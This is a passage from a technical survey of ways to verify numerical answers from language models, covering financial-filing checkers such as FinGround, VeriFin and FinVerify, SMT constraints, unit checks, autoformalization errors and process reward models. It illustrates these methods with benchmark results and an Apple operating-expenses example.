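A monitor can recompute a number even when the answer shows no working, if it can infer the formula from what the number is supposed to represent. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this for answers about company filings. It first retrieves passages and tables. It then splits the answer into claims that it can check separately and sorts them into six types, one of which covers calculated figures.

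For a claim such as "gross margin was 62.4%", the system selects one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recomputes the result. Here it gets 58.1%, which contradicts the claim. The system allows differences of up to 0.5% for rounding. Apple's 61,151 is 1.6% too low and would fail, but an error in the hundreds digit that gave 62,051 would pass.

For a number copied from a table, the system checks the value, unit, period and entity against the table. It would therefore reject "57,467 million in fiscal 2025", provided the claim names the year. Unstated periods caused 19% of the errors the system missed. A language model with 8 billion parameters labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Guo and colleagues trained this model on 3,200 examples that GPT-4o had labelled.

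The detection test used 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which three financial experts had labelled every claim. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. SelfCheckGPT, the comparison method, looks for disagreement among repeated answers.

| Type of claim | SelfCheckGPT | FinGround |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated figure | 71.3% | 90.2% |
| Copied number | 68.2% | 88.1% |
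| Comparison | 70.8% | 89.7% |
| Time period | 74.1% | 92.3% |
| All six types | 72.8% | 91.4% |

FinGround's large lead over repeated sampling is about the same for calculated figures as for copied numbers, so recomputation cannot explain all of it. A comparison with FActScore gives better evidence of the effect of recomputation, because FActScore also splits answers into claims but does not recompute anything. FActScore reached 76.7% overall but only 58.4% on calculated figures. On 200 calculated claims from the same answers, it caught 57% of the errors, while FinGround caught all of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems also differ in other ways.

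They then tested the whole system, which also rewrites the claims it cannot support and cites the table cells it used. Each cell in the table below gives the share of claims that the filing contradicts or does not support, followed by the accuracy of the answers.

| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 18.6% / 73.4% | 15.2% / 77.1% | 22.4% / 65.2% |
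| FinGround | 3.6% / 75.1% | 3.8% / 78.3% | 4.9% / 67.9% |
| FinGround without rewriting | 3.6% / 70.2% | 3.8% / 72.7% | 4.9% / 58.4% |
| FinGround without claim types | 7.2% / 74.8% | 8.1% / 77.9% | 11.7% / 66.3% |
| FinGround without table retrieval | 5.9% / 72.4% | 10.6% / 71.8% | 9.4% / 61.2% |

Unsupported claims fell by about four fifths, while accuracy rose by only one to three points. Part of the fall came from better retrieval, which on its own lowered GPT-4o's rate of unsupported claims on FinQA from 18.6% to 11.3%. Removing unsupported claims does not necessarily make the answer correct, because a claim can agree with the filing and still not answer the question. For example, "Operating expenses were 57,467 million in fiscal 2024" is true but is the wrong answer to a question about 2025. The ablations remove one part of the system at a time but never recomputation alone, so its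 own contribution is unknown.

Rewriting also introduced errors in 4.1% of the rewritten claims. In one case, the system rewrote a false claim about a rise in operating margin to say that the rise was 1.2 percentage points, but the correct value was 1.14. A second recomputation would have rejected the new number, which is 5% too high.

FinGround costs $0.003 per question, compared with $0.047 when GPT-4o does the checking and $0.062 for SelfCheckGPT. It takes less than 3.8 seconds for 95% of questions.

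Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot with 24 analysts at one financial firm, who asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of the analysts rated the system at least four out of five for practical use. The analysts reported 27 errors the system had missed, about 15 of which were calculated figures whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages. The pilot had no control group, and analysts could only report errors they noticed. They may have overlooked numbers that were only slightly off, which are also hard for the system to detect. In a test on 50 false values within 5% of the truth, it caught 71%.

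*RePanda* (2025) is more flexible and translates each claim about a table into a query in pandas, a Python library for tables. It judged 84.7% of claims correctly on a set of tables it had not been trained on. Because the query comes from the claim, RePanda, like FinGround, can accept a true statement about the wrong year. A verifier has to start from the original question to catch this error.

### When solver and verifier make the same mistake

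Starting from the question does not guarantee a different reading of it. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $f$ the chance that the verifier rejects a right answer, and $c$ the chance that it arrives at the same wrong number as the model. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

$$\frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose $e$ and $f$ are both 0.1. If the verifier almost never repeats a wrong number ($c = 0.01$), only 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong. With $c = 0.3$ the share is 3.6%. With $c = 0.9$ it is 10%, the same as without a verifier, because the verifier is as likely to confirm a wrong answer as a right one.

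When the model's error is an arithmetic slip, $c$ should be very small, because an interpreter does not drop carries. But $c$ can be large if the table is misleading. For example, a program that searches the row "Total operating expenses" in the blanked-out Apple statement finds the 2024 total, 57,467, but no value for 2025, so a model and a verifier that both use this row may both return the 2024 total.

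None of these studies measures $c$ for financial numbers, and the nearest count comes from engineering. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, which simulates how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. The agents that wrote the programs had tested them before submitting them. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an unverified assumption or an error. In other cases the tests were too narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a cube aligned with the axes. A program for reading income statements would have the same problem if its author tested it only on a statement with one year, because there would be no other year's column to choose by mistake.

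Using another model for the check helps only partly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same fixed claims, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Probes on the models' activations lowered this to 9.1% because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A stronger verifier may therefore make fewer errors, but those it does make may be more like the solver's.

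A stronger verifier can still be worth using. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models write four solutions to each mathematics or science problem, then had a checker read them and choose an answer. With a stronger model as the checker, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with a majority vote. When the solver checked the same solutions with the same prompt, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a majority vote. The stronger checker was also a different model, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of strength from that of independence. The checker ran only when the four answers disagreed, so it could not correct a wrong answer that the solver gave all four times.

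Human programmers have the same problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. Knight and Leveson found in a well-known experiment that such programs often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to programmers interpreting an ambiguous specification in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the idea to 23 models and three programming languages. Combining programs improved reliability on average, but some still failed together, and most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. A vague question about a company's "debt" has the same weakness, so a second model may well choose the same line of the balance sheet as the first.

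Writing the two versions in different languages somewhat reduces the overlap in their errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on formal descriptions of what a program should do. When both descriptions were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if the model wrote them in one language and 21.9% if it used two. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

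## Checking claims with symbolic solvers

A verifier that recomputes an answer can repeat the first model's misreading of the question or the table. It is less likely to do so if the inputs and the formula come from a source that no language model wrote. American public companies provide such a source by filing their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with a machine-readable concept, period and unit. Some verifiers turn these figures and the claim into constraints and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once.

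### From a claim to constraints

VeriFin, the system built by Hall and colleagues, uses the solver Z3 and writes one formula for each candidate answer $v_c$:

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_i (x_i = m_i^*) \;\wedge\; (\hat{v} = f(x)) \;\wedge\; (|\hat{v} - v_c| \le \tau).$$

The $x_i$ are the figures that go into the calculation, the $m_i^*$ are their values in the filing, $f$ is the formula and $\hat{v}$ is its result. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The tolerance $\tau$ is 0.5 for figures in millions. For Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, the constraints are

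$$x_1 = 34{,}550, \quad x_2 = 27{,}601, \quad \hat{v} = x_1 + x_2, \quad |\hat{v} - v_c| \le 0.5.$$

If the candidate is 62,151, all four constraints can hold, so Z3 returns "satisfiable" and VeriFin accepts the answer. If the candidate is 57,467, the total for 2024, the first three constraints force $\hat{v}$ to be 62,151, which differs from the candidate by 4,684. The last constraint therefore fails, and Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

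Z3 can also return an unsatisfiable core, a conflicting subset of the constraints. Here the core contains all four, because dropping any one of them removes the conflict. Without $x_2 = 27{,}601$, for example, $x_2$ could be 22,917 and the sum would be 57,467. The core therefore doesn't show which constraint is wrong. If the candidate were right and the verifier had read the wrong column, all four would still conflict.

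For a sum like this, a calculator and a comparison would do the same job as the solver. The core may be more useful as feedback. When Hall and colleagues told Qwen3-30B which constraints conflicted, it corrected 46% of its rejected answers on their XBRLFiling benchmark at the first attempt. When it received only a generic request to try again, it corrected 6.5%. But the two conditions used different subsets of the rejected answers, so the gap may not be due to the feedback alone.

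### Where the formula comes from

What distinguishes VeriFin from most recomputation is the origin of $f$. In an XBRL filing, the company declares calculation relationships, which state that a subtotal is a weighted sum of other tagged figures:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

Both of Apple's operating expenses have a weight of +1. For operating income, gross profit would have a weight of +1 and operating expenses a weight of −1, which gives 195,201 − 62,151 = 133,050, the figure in Apple's statement. A declared relationship rules out subtracting one expense from the other, leaving one out or adding the cost of goods sold, regardless of what the answering model did.

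Many questions ask for something other than a declared subtotal, so VeriFin looks for a formula in a fixed order: an operation stated in the question, the filing's calculation relationships, a registry of financial metrics that Hall and colleagues compiled, and finally a definition in the filing's text. If none of these gives a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin abstains.

A language model still reads the question and proposes the metric, the inputs, the period and the unit. VeriFin then matches each input to a tagged concept and uses a filed figure only if its period and unit fit the proposal. For concepts it finds through the registry, the filed value replaces the number the model extracted, so a miscopied digit doesn't affect the result. A wrong period can still lead the verifier to use the wrong figure.

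### VeriFin's results

XBRLFiling has 600 questions about subtotals in the annual reports of 28 companies, including the Apple question. Hall and colleagues added 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, a document-based dataset related to TAT-QA. Six models answered all of them. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows how many correct answers it accepted and rejected, and how often it abstained.

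| Answering model | XBRLFiling (600) | FinanceBench (67) | TAT-DQA (403) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 560 / 37 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 20 | 282 / 28 / 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 / 46 / 7 | 28 / 9 / 13 | 244 / 55 / 80 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 / 49 / 8 | 32 / 9 / 12 | 191 / 61 / 103 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 / 63 / 2 | 24 / 8 / 15 | 196 / 73 / 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 50 / 16 | 10 / 12 / 28 | 48 / 53 / 129 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 73 / 10 | 10 / 7 / 34 | 62 / 71 / 152 |

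VeriFin's coverage was at least 97% on XBRLFiling but only 49% to 82% on FinanceBench and 62% to 80% on TAT-DQA. In several cases where VeriFin abstained, the filing contained the necessary figures, but it failed to connect them to the concept in the question.

VeriFin's rejections are often wrong. GPT-5.5 made only three errors on XBRLFiling, and VeriFin rejected all three along with 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected 73 of 108 correct answers. This is surprising because VeriFin builds its formula independently of the answer. Some of these rejections may occur because the grading rules differ from VeriFin's criteria. Hall and colleagues mention this possibility but do not count how often it happens.

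A verifier adds little when the model is nearly always right, and using one can lower accuracy. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested an agent that split problems into parts and checked them with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. The paper attributes the variation mainly to how the model split up the problems. The test set is tiny, but VeriFin's results for GPT-5.5 show the same risk.

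VeriFin's advantage over language models acting as judges also depended on the answering model. For Qwen3-30B on XBRLFiling, the judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. For GPT-5.5 on TAT-DQA, the judge accepted nearly every answer, including about 370 correct ones and 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted none of those 31, but it also accepted only 282 correct answers. On XBRLFiling, GPT-5.5 gave three wrong answers, of which the judge accepted one and two other automated claim checkers accepted none.

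### How much the zero shows

Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the calculation relationships that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin reads the same relationships. If VeriFin finds the right relationship and facts, its expected value is the reference answer, so only wrong answers within rounding distance can pass. Its zero false accepts on this benchmark therefore follow largely from how the benchmark was built. The benchmark does test whether VeriFin can find the right relationship and facts, and the correct answers it rejected show that it sometimes cannot.

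When VeriFin builds the wrong check, it accepts a wrong answer only if the answering model arrives at the same wrong number. There were no such cases, which suggests that they are rare for questions about declared subtotals. They may be more common for ambiguous questions.

FinanceBench is not an entirely independent test either. Of the registry's 59 metrics, 19 are specific to FinanceBench, with definitions taken from its questions. VeriFin would lack such entries for new questions and would probably abstain more often. TAT-DQA avoids both problems, but Hall and colleagues kept only questions with a matching XBRL filing that passed further eligibility checks. Its results may not carry over to questions without such data.

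Finding no errors among the accepted answers is also weaker evidence of high precision when few answers were accepted. For GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, all 560 accepted answers were correct, which gives a 95% interval for precision of 99.3% to 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B on FinanceBench, only ten answers were accepted. All ten were correct, but the interval is 69.2% to 100%.

### Five checks instead of one

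FinVerify, by Guan and colleagues, uses VeriFin's kind of check as one component of a broader system. Its five protocols correspond to the five causes of error that the researchers found in 190 wrong agent runs:

| Protocol | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | whether the cited documents were public by the date in the question |
| Source fidelity | whether the inputs appear in the evidence and agree with filed figures |
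| Comparability | whether periods, units, entities and accounting bases match |
| Accounting integrity | whether the calculation is right and fits the declared relationships |
| Financial-model fidelity | whether the formula matches the definition of the metric |

FinVerify uses fixed rules to determine which protocols apply to an answer. It accepts the answer only if every applicable protocol passes, rejects it if any proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. A language model extracts each input along with its period, its unit and a verbatim quote. A program discards quotes that do not appear in the evidence, but it can't check whether the model assigned the right period to a genuine quote.

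One example shows why the formula needs its own source. A model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025 as 8,946 million dollars. The language model in FinVerify reconstructed this as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102. The sum is correct and the figures are in the filing, and the answer passed all the other applicable checks. But the company's declared relationship also includes inventories of 4,804, which brings the total to 13,750. Z3 found the conflict, and FinVerify rejected the answer. Without the declared relationship, FinVerify would have confirmed the wrong total, because its own language model had also left out inventories.

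Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers. The table gives precision for the accepted answers. "No check" means accepting every answer that contains a number or, for the agent runs, every final answer.

| Benchmark | Precision, no check | Precision, FinVerify | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 83.9% | 99.8% | 1 of 96 | 484 of 501 |
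| FinanceBench | 67.2% | 87.9% | 4 of 22 | 29 of 45 |
| Agent runs | 46.8% | 76.7% | 21 of 190 | 69 of 167 |
| FinQA | 83.9% | 89.0% | 49 of 93 | 397 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | 90.9% | 92.1% | 43 of 54 | 501 of 541 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify made one false accept in 596 decisions. This run compared the answers directly with the declared sums, without Z3, so the solver did not contribute to the result. Like VeriFin's result, it is circular because the benchmark and the verifier use the same relationships. On the same 600 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, FinVerify rejected 17 correct answers and VeriFin rejected 46.

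FinQA and TAT-QA provide only a passage and a table, with no tagged facts or declared relationships. FinVerify accepted about half of the wrong answers on FinQA and four fifths of those on TAT-QA. Of the 17 answers it rejected on TAT-QA, 13 were correct. Without an independent source for the formula, it mostly checks that the numbers appear in the text and that the calculation is consistent, so an answer with a binding error can pass.

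The four false accepts on FinanceBench are less clear-cut. The reference answers are sentences. In one case, the accepted value was −3.0 and the reference described a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. That is the right change in percentage points, so the grader may have been too strict.

Guan and colleagues also compared FinVerify with a language-model judge, which rejected 247 correct answers on XBRLFiling. But the judge was given only a redacted excerpt, whereas FinVerify had the whole filing. The judge also lacked some of FinVerify's evidence on FinanceBench and the agent runs. On FinQA and TAT-QA, where both had the same evidence, the judge rejected far more correct answers than FinVerify, although its precision on TAT-QA was slightly higher, at 93.1%.

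There are no ablations, so the contribution of each protocol is unknown. The result on agent runs is also in-sample, since the 190 wrong runs that shaped the protocols are part of the test set. Even so, FinVerify accepted only 41% of the correct runs.

### Checking the filing itself

Declared relationships are useful only if the filing is consistent with them. Suppose a company reports total assets of 100 but tags current assets of 60 and noncurrent assets of 45, which add up to 105. A verifier that enforces the relationship would reject an answer of 100, even though that is the figure in the filing.

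*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding such inconsistencies. Two language-model agents search the filing and the accounting taxonomy, a third coordinates them when they disagree, and ordinary programs check signs, sums and breakdowns. The test set was 1,000 violations that a rule engine had already recorded. For each violation, the system had to report the filed value and the correct value.

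With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it got both right in 87.7% of cases. Nearly all of this accuracy came from the programs, which got 86.7% without a language model. In a smaller test of 300 cases, removing the programs lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 88.7% to 62.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 83.3% to 23.3%.

Language models helped more when the programs were incomplete. When a sign checker covered only some concepts, letting the agents report violations it had missed raised Sonnet's accuracy from 69.7% to 84.3% but lowered the smaller Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 68.3% to 59.7%.

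Every case in the test contained a violation, so the test does not measure how often the system would flag a correct filing. A program that called every filing inconsistent would have identified all 1,000 violations, though it would not have found the right values. Minus signs could cause false alarms, because a negative figure is an error for many concepts but normal for others, such as an accumulated deficit.

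### Units and dimensions

Scientific problems have no calculation relationships filed with a regulator, but physical quantities come with a constraint of their own. In a valid equation, both sides must have the same dimensions. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) illustrates this with the buoyant force on a submerged object, $F = \rho g V$, where $\rho$ is the density of the fluid, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $V$ is the displaced volume:

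$$\frac{\text{kg}}{\text{m}^3} \cdot \frac{\text{m}}{\text{s}^2} \cdot \text{m}^3 = \frac{\text{kg} \cdot \text{m}}{\text{s}^2},$$

which is the unit of force. A program can do this by storing each quantity's dimensions as a list of exponents. With mass, length and time in that order, density is (1, −3, 0), acceleration is (0, 1, −2) and volume is (0, 3, 0). Multiplying quantities adds the exponents, which gives (1, 1, −2) for force. *Lean4Physics* (2025) builds such a system into the proof checker Lean, with seven base units that also cover current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity.

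Two quantities can be added or subtracted only if they have the same dimensions. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a compiler accepts the expression $F - ma$, force minus mass times acceleration, but rejects it if a programmer replaces acceleration with velocity.

A wrong formula can still pass this check if it has the wrong dimensionless factor, such as $4\pi$, or uses the initial velocity instead of the final one. The check cannot catch any of the seven wrong answers to the Apple question, because they are all amounts of money. "Thousand dollars" and "million dollars" have the same dimension, so only a check on the value can tell them apart.

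*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines unit checks with recomputation. A model writes each step in a fixed format, a program recomputes it and compares the units, and a trained grader then judges whether the step makes sense in context. On 100 longer mathematics problems, 21% of the solutions that used ordinary Python ran without an error message but had faulty logic, compared with 5% for the combined system. This is weak evidence for unit checking itself, because mathematics problems rarely involve physical units and the system also included the grader. On science questions, adding the program to the trained grader raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The program's results also depend on correct starting values, and the model that extracted these from the question captured the full set in 95.2% of validation cases.

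Extraction is harder in ordinary prose. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) tested checkers on 1,500 pairs, each containing a scientific sentence and a summary of it. In one pair, a drug concentration of 12 nM (nanomolar, an amount of substance per volume) became 12 mg/mL (a mass per volume) in the summary. The checkers classified each summary as correct or as having one of four kinds of error. The score is F1 averaged over the five classes.

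| Checker | Average F1 | F1 on scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing neural fact-checker | 0.295 | 0 |
| Rule-based unit checker | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 0.967 |

The rule-based checker beat the existing neural fact-checkers but did far worse than a current language model. It recognised only 48% of correct conversions, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K. Converting units is trivial for a program, so the failures probably came from finding the quantities in the text and pairing them up. Two of the error classes covered mistaken comparisons and unsupported claims rather than units, and these are hard to capture in rules.

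Checking units also requires assigning them correctly. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the unit exponents for each column of a dataset. It then compares the exponents one by one with retrieved records.

### Errors in translating text into logic

VeriFin restricts its formulas to known sources, so a model has little chance to write the wrong constraint. For more varied problems, a language model has to translate the text into logic, which is called autoformalization. Suppose the model writes Apple's last constraint as $\hat{v} - v_c \le 0.5$, without the absolute value. The correct answer, 62,151, still passes and 57,467 still fails. But 283,111 now passes too, because 62,151 − 283,111 is negative.

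In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes stay hidden. They call two translations equivalent if each implies the other, which Z3 can test given a reference translation. Of 950 model-generated translations, 260 gave the same verdict as the reference but were not equivalent to it. A typical mistake is writing "less than" for "greater than". The verdict can't be used to find these cases because it is the same for right and wrong translations, so its AUROC is 0.5.

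Agreement among five samples reached an AUROC of 0.863 on this set. Singh and colleagues trained a language model with 27 billion parameters to compare the original text with the translation, and it reached 0.961. This is a good result, but the solver's guarantee then depends on another model interpreting the text correctly. About 300 of the test translations came from problems whose wording had appeared in training. Without them, the model's AUROC was 0.955.

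Another approach is to translate the logic back into ordinary language, formalize it again and have a solver compare the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this method to find the step where the meaning changed. The method does not need a reference translation, but if both versions contain the same misreading, they will look consistent. In Singh and colleagues' test on a separate set of translations, a round-trip method reached an AUROC of only 0.578.

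A translator can also correct the error it was supposed to expose. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a common case, a student had left out a matrix transpose, the faulty step would not compile in Lean, and the system kept revising the translation until it compiled. Lean then approved a step that the student had not written. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-6, a current model, turned a wrong proof into a correct Lean proof. In a runtime monitor, this kind of repair would cause a false accept.

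Translations can also lose the content of a claim. In examples from *FormalScience* (2026), a quantum state vector became a single complex number, and some physics calculations became trivial statements that Lean could prove.

### What the solver leaves to interpretation

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) turned claims in research papers into executable tests. The tests detected all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in result tables and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Two language-model judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319 of the errors. But only 54 of 243 real claims could be faithfully expressed as tests and connected to evidence. The tests gave a definite result for 40 of these and found eight violations. Two were confirmed errors in published papers, and four others came from mistakes made while converting the papers into structured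 data.

Checking a claim includes deciding what it covers. One paper claimed that its measure predicted accuracy better than the usual one on four named datasets, and explicitly excluded a fifth, on which the usual measure did better. A test that included every row of the table would have rejected a true claim, even with correct arithmetic.

The specification matters just as much for simulations. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, wrote a program that reads the equation out of simulation code and compares it with the intended one. It accepted all 962 rewrites that preserved the physics and none of the 1,313 that changed it. When they used it to help models repair their code, the benefit depended on who had specified the intended equation. Feedback based on the model's own misreading of the request could carry the same mistake into the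 code, and was then less useful than having the model check itself.

Financial verifiers have the same dependence. VeriFin made two kinds of error even though Z3 solved the constraints correctly each time. It used the wrong fiscal year, and it once mistook net property and equipment, from which depreciation has already been subtracted, for the gross figure. It then adjusted for depreciation again and rejected a correct answer.

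Once the inputs and formula are fixed, the solver catches a dropped carry in the answer. The verdict then depends on how the verifier interprets the question. Claude Opus 5.5 mistook Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within one year for its current debt. A verifier that made the same mistake would accept 4,892 and reject the correct 4,955, and the solver would not detect either error.

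## Grading the written steps

Some monitors check the model's written solution for the step that went wrong, which a verifier that builds its own formula from a filing doesn't need to do. Many of these monitors use a process reward model, which scores each step. Researchers developed process reward models mainly to train other models or to choose among several solutions, but a monitor can use the same scores to flag a single answer.

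### Where step labels come from

Training a process reward model requires labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong, and in early work people provided them. With *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites as a landmark, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of human step labels for mathematics problems.

Human labels are expensive, so many later projects estimate them by sampling. A model receives the solution up to step $t$ and finishes it $N$ times. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, the label is the share of these continuations whose answer $v_i$ matches the reference answer $v^*$:

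$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i = v^*].$$

Only the labelling requires the reference answer, so the trained grader can work without it.

The share of continuations that reach the right answer is an imperfect measure of whether a step is correct, because a model can notice a wrong figure and correct it later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, found many wrong steps from which some continuations still reached the right answer. They therefore divided the share after the step by the share before it and labelled the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. If a step lowers the share from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong, whereas a rule that accepts any step with at least one successful continuation would accept it.

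Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge every step, and they discarded any solution where the two methods disagreed. This removed about 51% of the data, which probably made the labels cleaner but may also have removed many of the hardest cases.

Running the code provides some labels for steps that use tools. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled a step in a scientific solution as wrong if its code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds. Code can also run without crashing but use the wrong column, so a step that passed this check still had to lead to the right answer in enough sampled continuations to be labelled correct.

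In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) created errors by changing one step in a verified solution and recomputing everything after it from the wrong value. The later steps stay consistent with the error, so a grader cannot find it just by looking for a contradiction. Chi and Wang worked mainly on logic problems and report only preliminary results on transfer to mathematics.

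### From step scores to one score

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two kinds of process reward model. One gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and the other writes an explanation before each verdict. A monitor can score each step by the probability that the reward model gives to the step having no error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Other systems use the minimum or the mean.

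The solution below gives Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 but takes the second operand from the 2024 column. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Grader that reads the year correctly | Grader that misreads the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add research and development to selling, general and administrative costs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Research and development: 34,550 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
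| 3. Selling, general and administrative: 26,097 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 4. 34,550 + 26,097 = 60,647 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Step 4 scores well because its addition is correct given step 3. With the first grader, the error shows in both the product and the minimum of the step scores, but the high scores of the three good steps obscure it in the mean. With the second grader, no way of combining the scores reveals the error.

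The product of the step scores falls as solutions get longer, as a sum of token log-probabilities does. Twenty steps scored 0.97 each have a product of 0.54, while their minimum is still 0.97. But the minimum can be the same for a solution with one doubtful step and a solution with five.

### Finding the first wrong step in mathematics

*ProcessBench*, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a grader can find the earliest wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on wrong solutions and on right ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores zero. *PRMBench*, from 2025, breaks errors down in more detail.

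In the comparison by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, Math-Shepherd, an early grader trained on sampled continuations, had an average F1 of 31.5 on ProcessBench. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a much larger specialised grader, scored 78.3. The best version of GenPRM reached 82.6. But o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 without special training as a grader. Specialised graders can still be worth using because they are small. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that tuning on as few as 8,000 step labels made a grader substantially better than a model acting as judge without such training.

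Today's general models are much stronger than o1-mini, so mathematics in plain text is no longer the hardest test of step grading. Recent work suggests that tool use is still hard to grade. On four scientific benchmarks, the Sci-PRM researchers found that GPT-5 mini was only slightly worse than their specialised grader on ordinary steps, but much worse on steps that called a tool, where a grader has to judge the arguments and units as well as the reasoning.

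### What running code adds

GenPRM writes an analysis of each step, writes and runs Python code to check it, and then gives a verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested these parts separately with the 7-billion-parameter version.

| What the grader produces before its verdict | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its result | 69.6 |
| Written analysis | 79.3 |
| Written analysis and code that nobody runs | 79.9 |
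| Written analysis and code, with its result | 80.5 |

The written analysis accounts for most of the improvement. Running the code adds only 0.6 points to a grader that already writes an analysis and code, perhaps because the grader can redo short calculations as it writes the analysis. Averaging eight gradings instead of using one raises the full system's score from 75.2 to 80.5. These scores do not separate arithmetic slips from other errors, so they cannot show how many slips a grader without tools misses.

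Code helps much more with tables. Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, hand-labelled 1,916 steps from solutions to questions about tables. They trained GenPRM-style graders on two of the four datasets, WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. The table shows the share of steps that each grader classified correctly.

| Grader | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
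|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, without code | 81.0% | 80.3% | 71.6% | 75.0% |
| 7B, with code | 91.4% | 90.1% | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| 32B, without code | 84.8% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| 32B, with code | 93.7% | 94.7% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| General 32B model as judge | 90.3% | 88.6% | 81.6% | 84.8% |

A grader that called every step correct would score 71% over the four datasets combined, so some of the results without code are not impressive. Code raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points. Tang and colleagues examined 60 steps where the verdicts with and without code differed, and the verdict with code was right in 43. Code helped with counts, totals, thresholds and looking up particular cells. Graders without tools therefore seem to miss numerical errors in tables, although the study doesn't report a separate rate for arithmetic errors.

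In the other 17 cases, code made the verdict worse. Some programs printed most of the table instead of the few cells that mattered. Others confused row numbers that count the header with row numbers that don't, so the grader made its own binding error by reading the wrong row.

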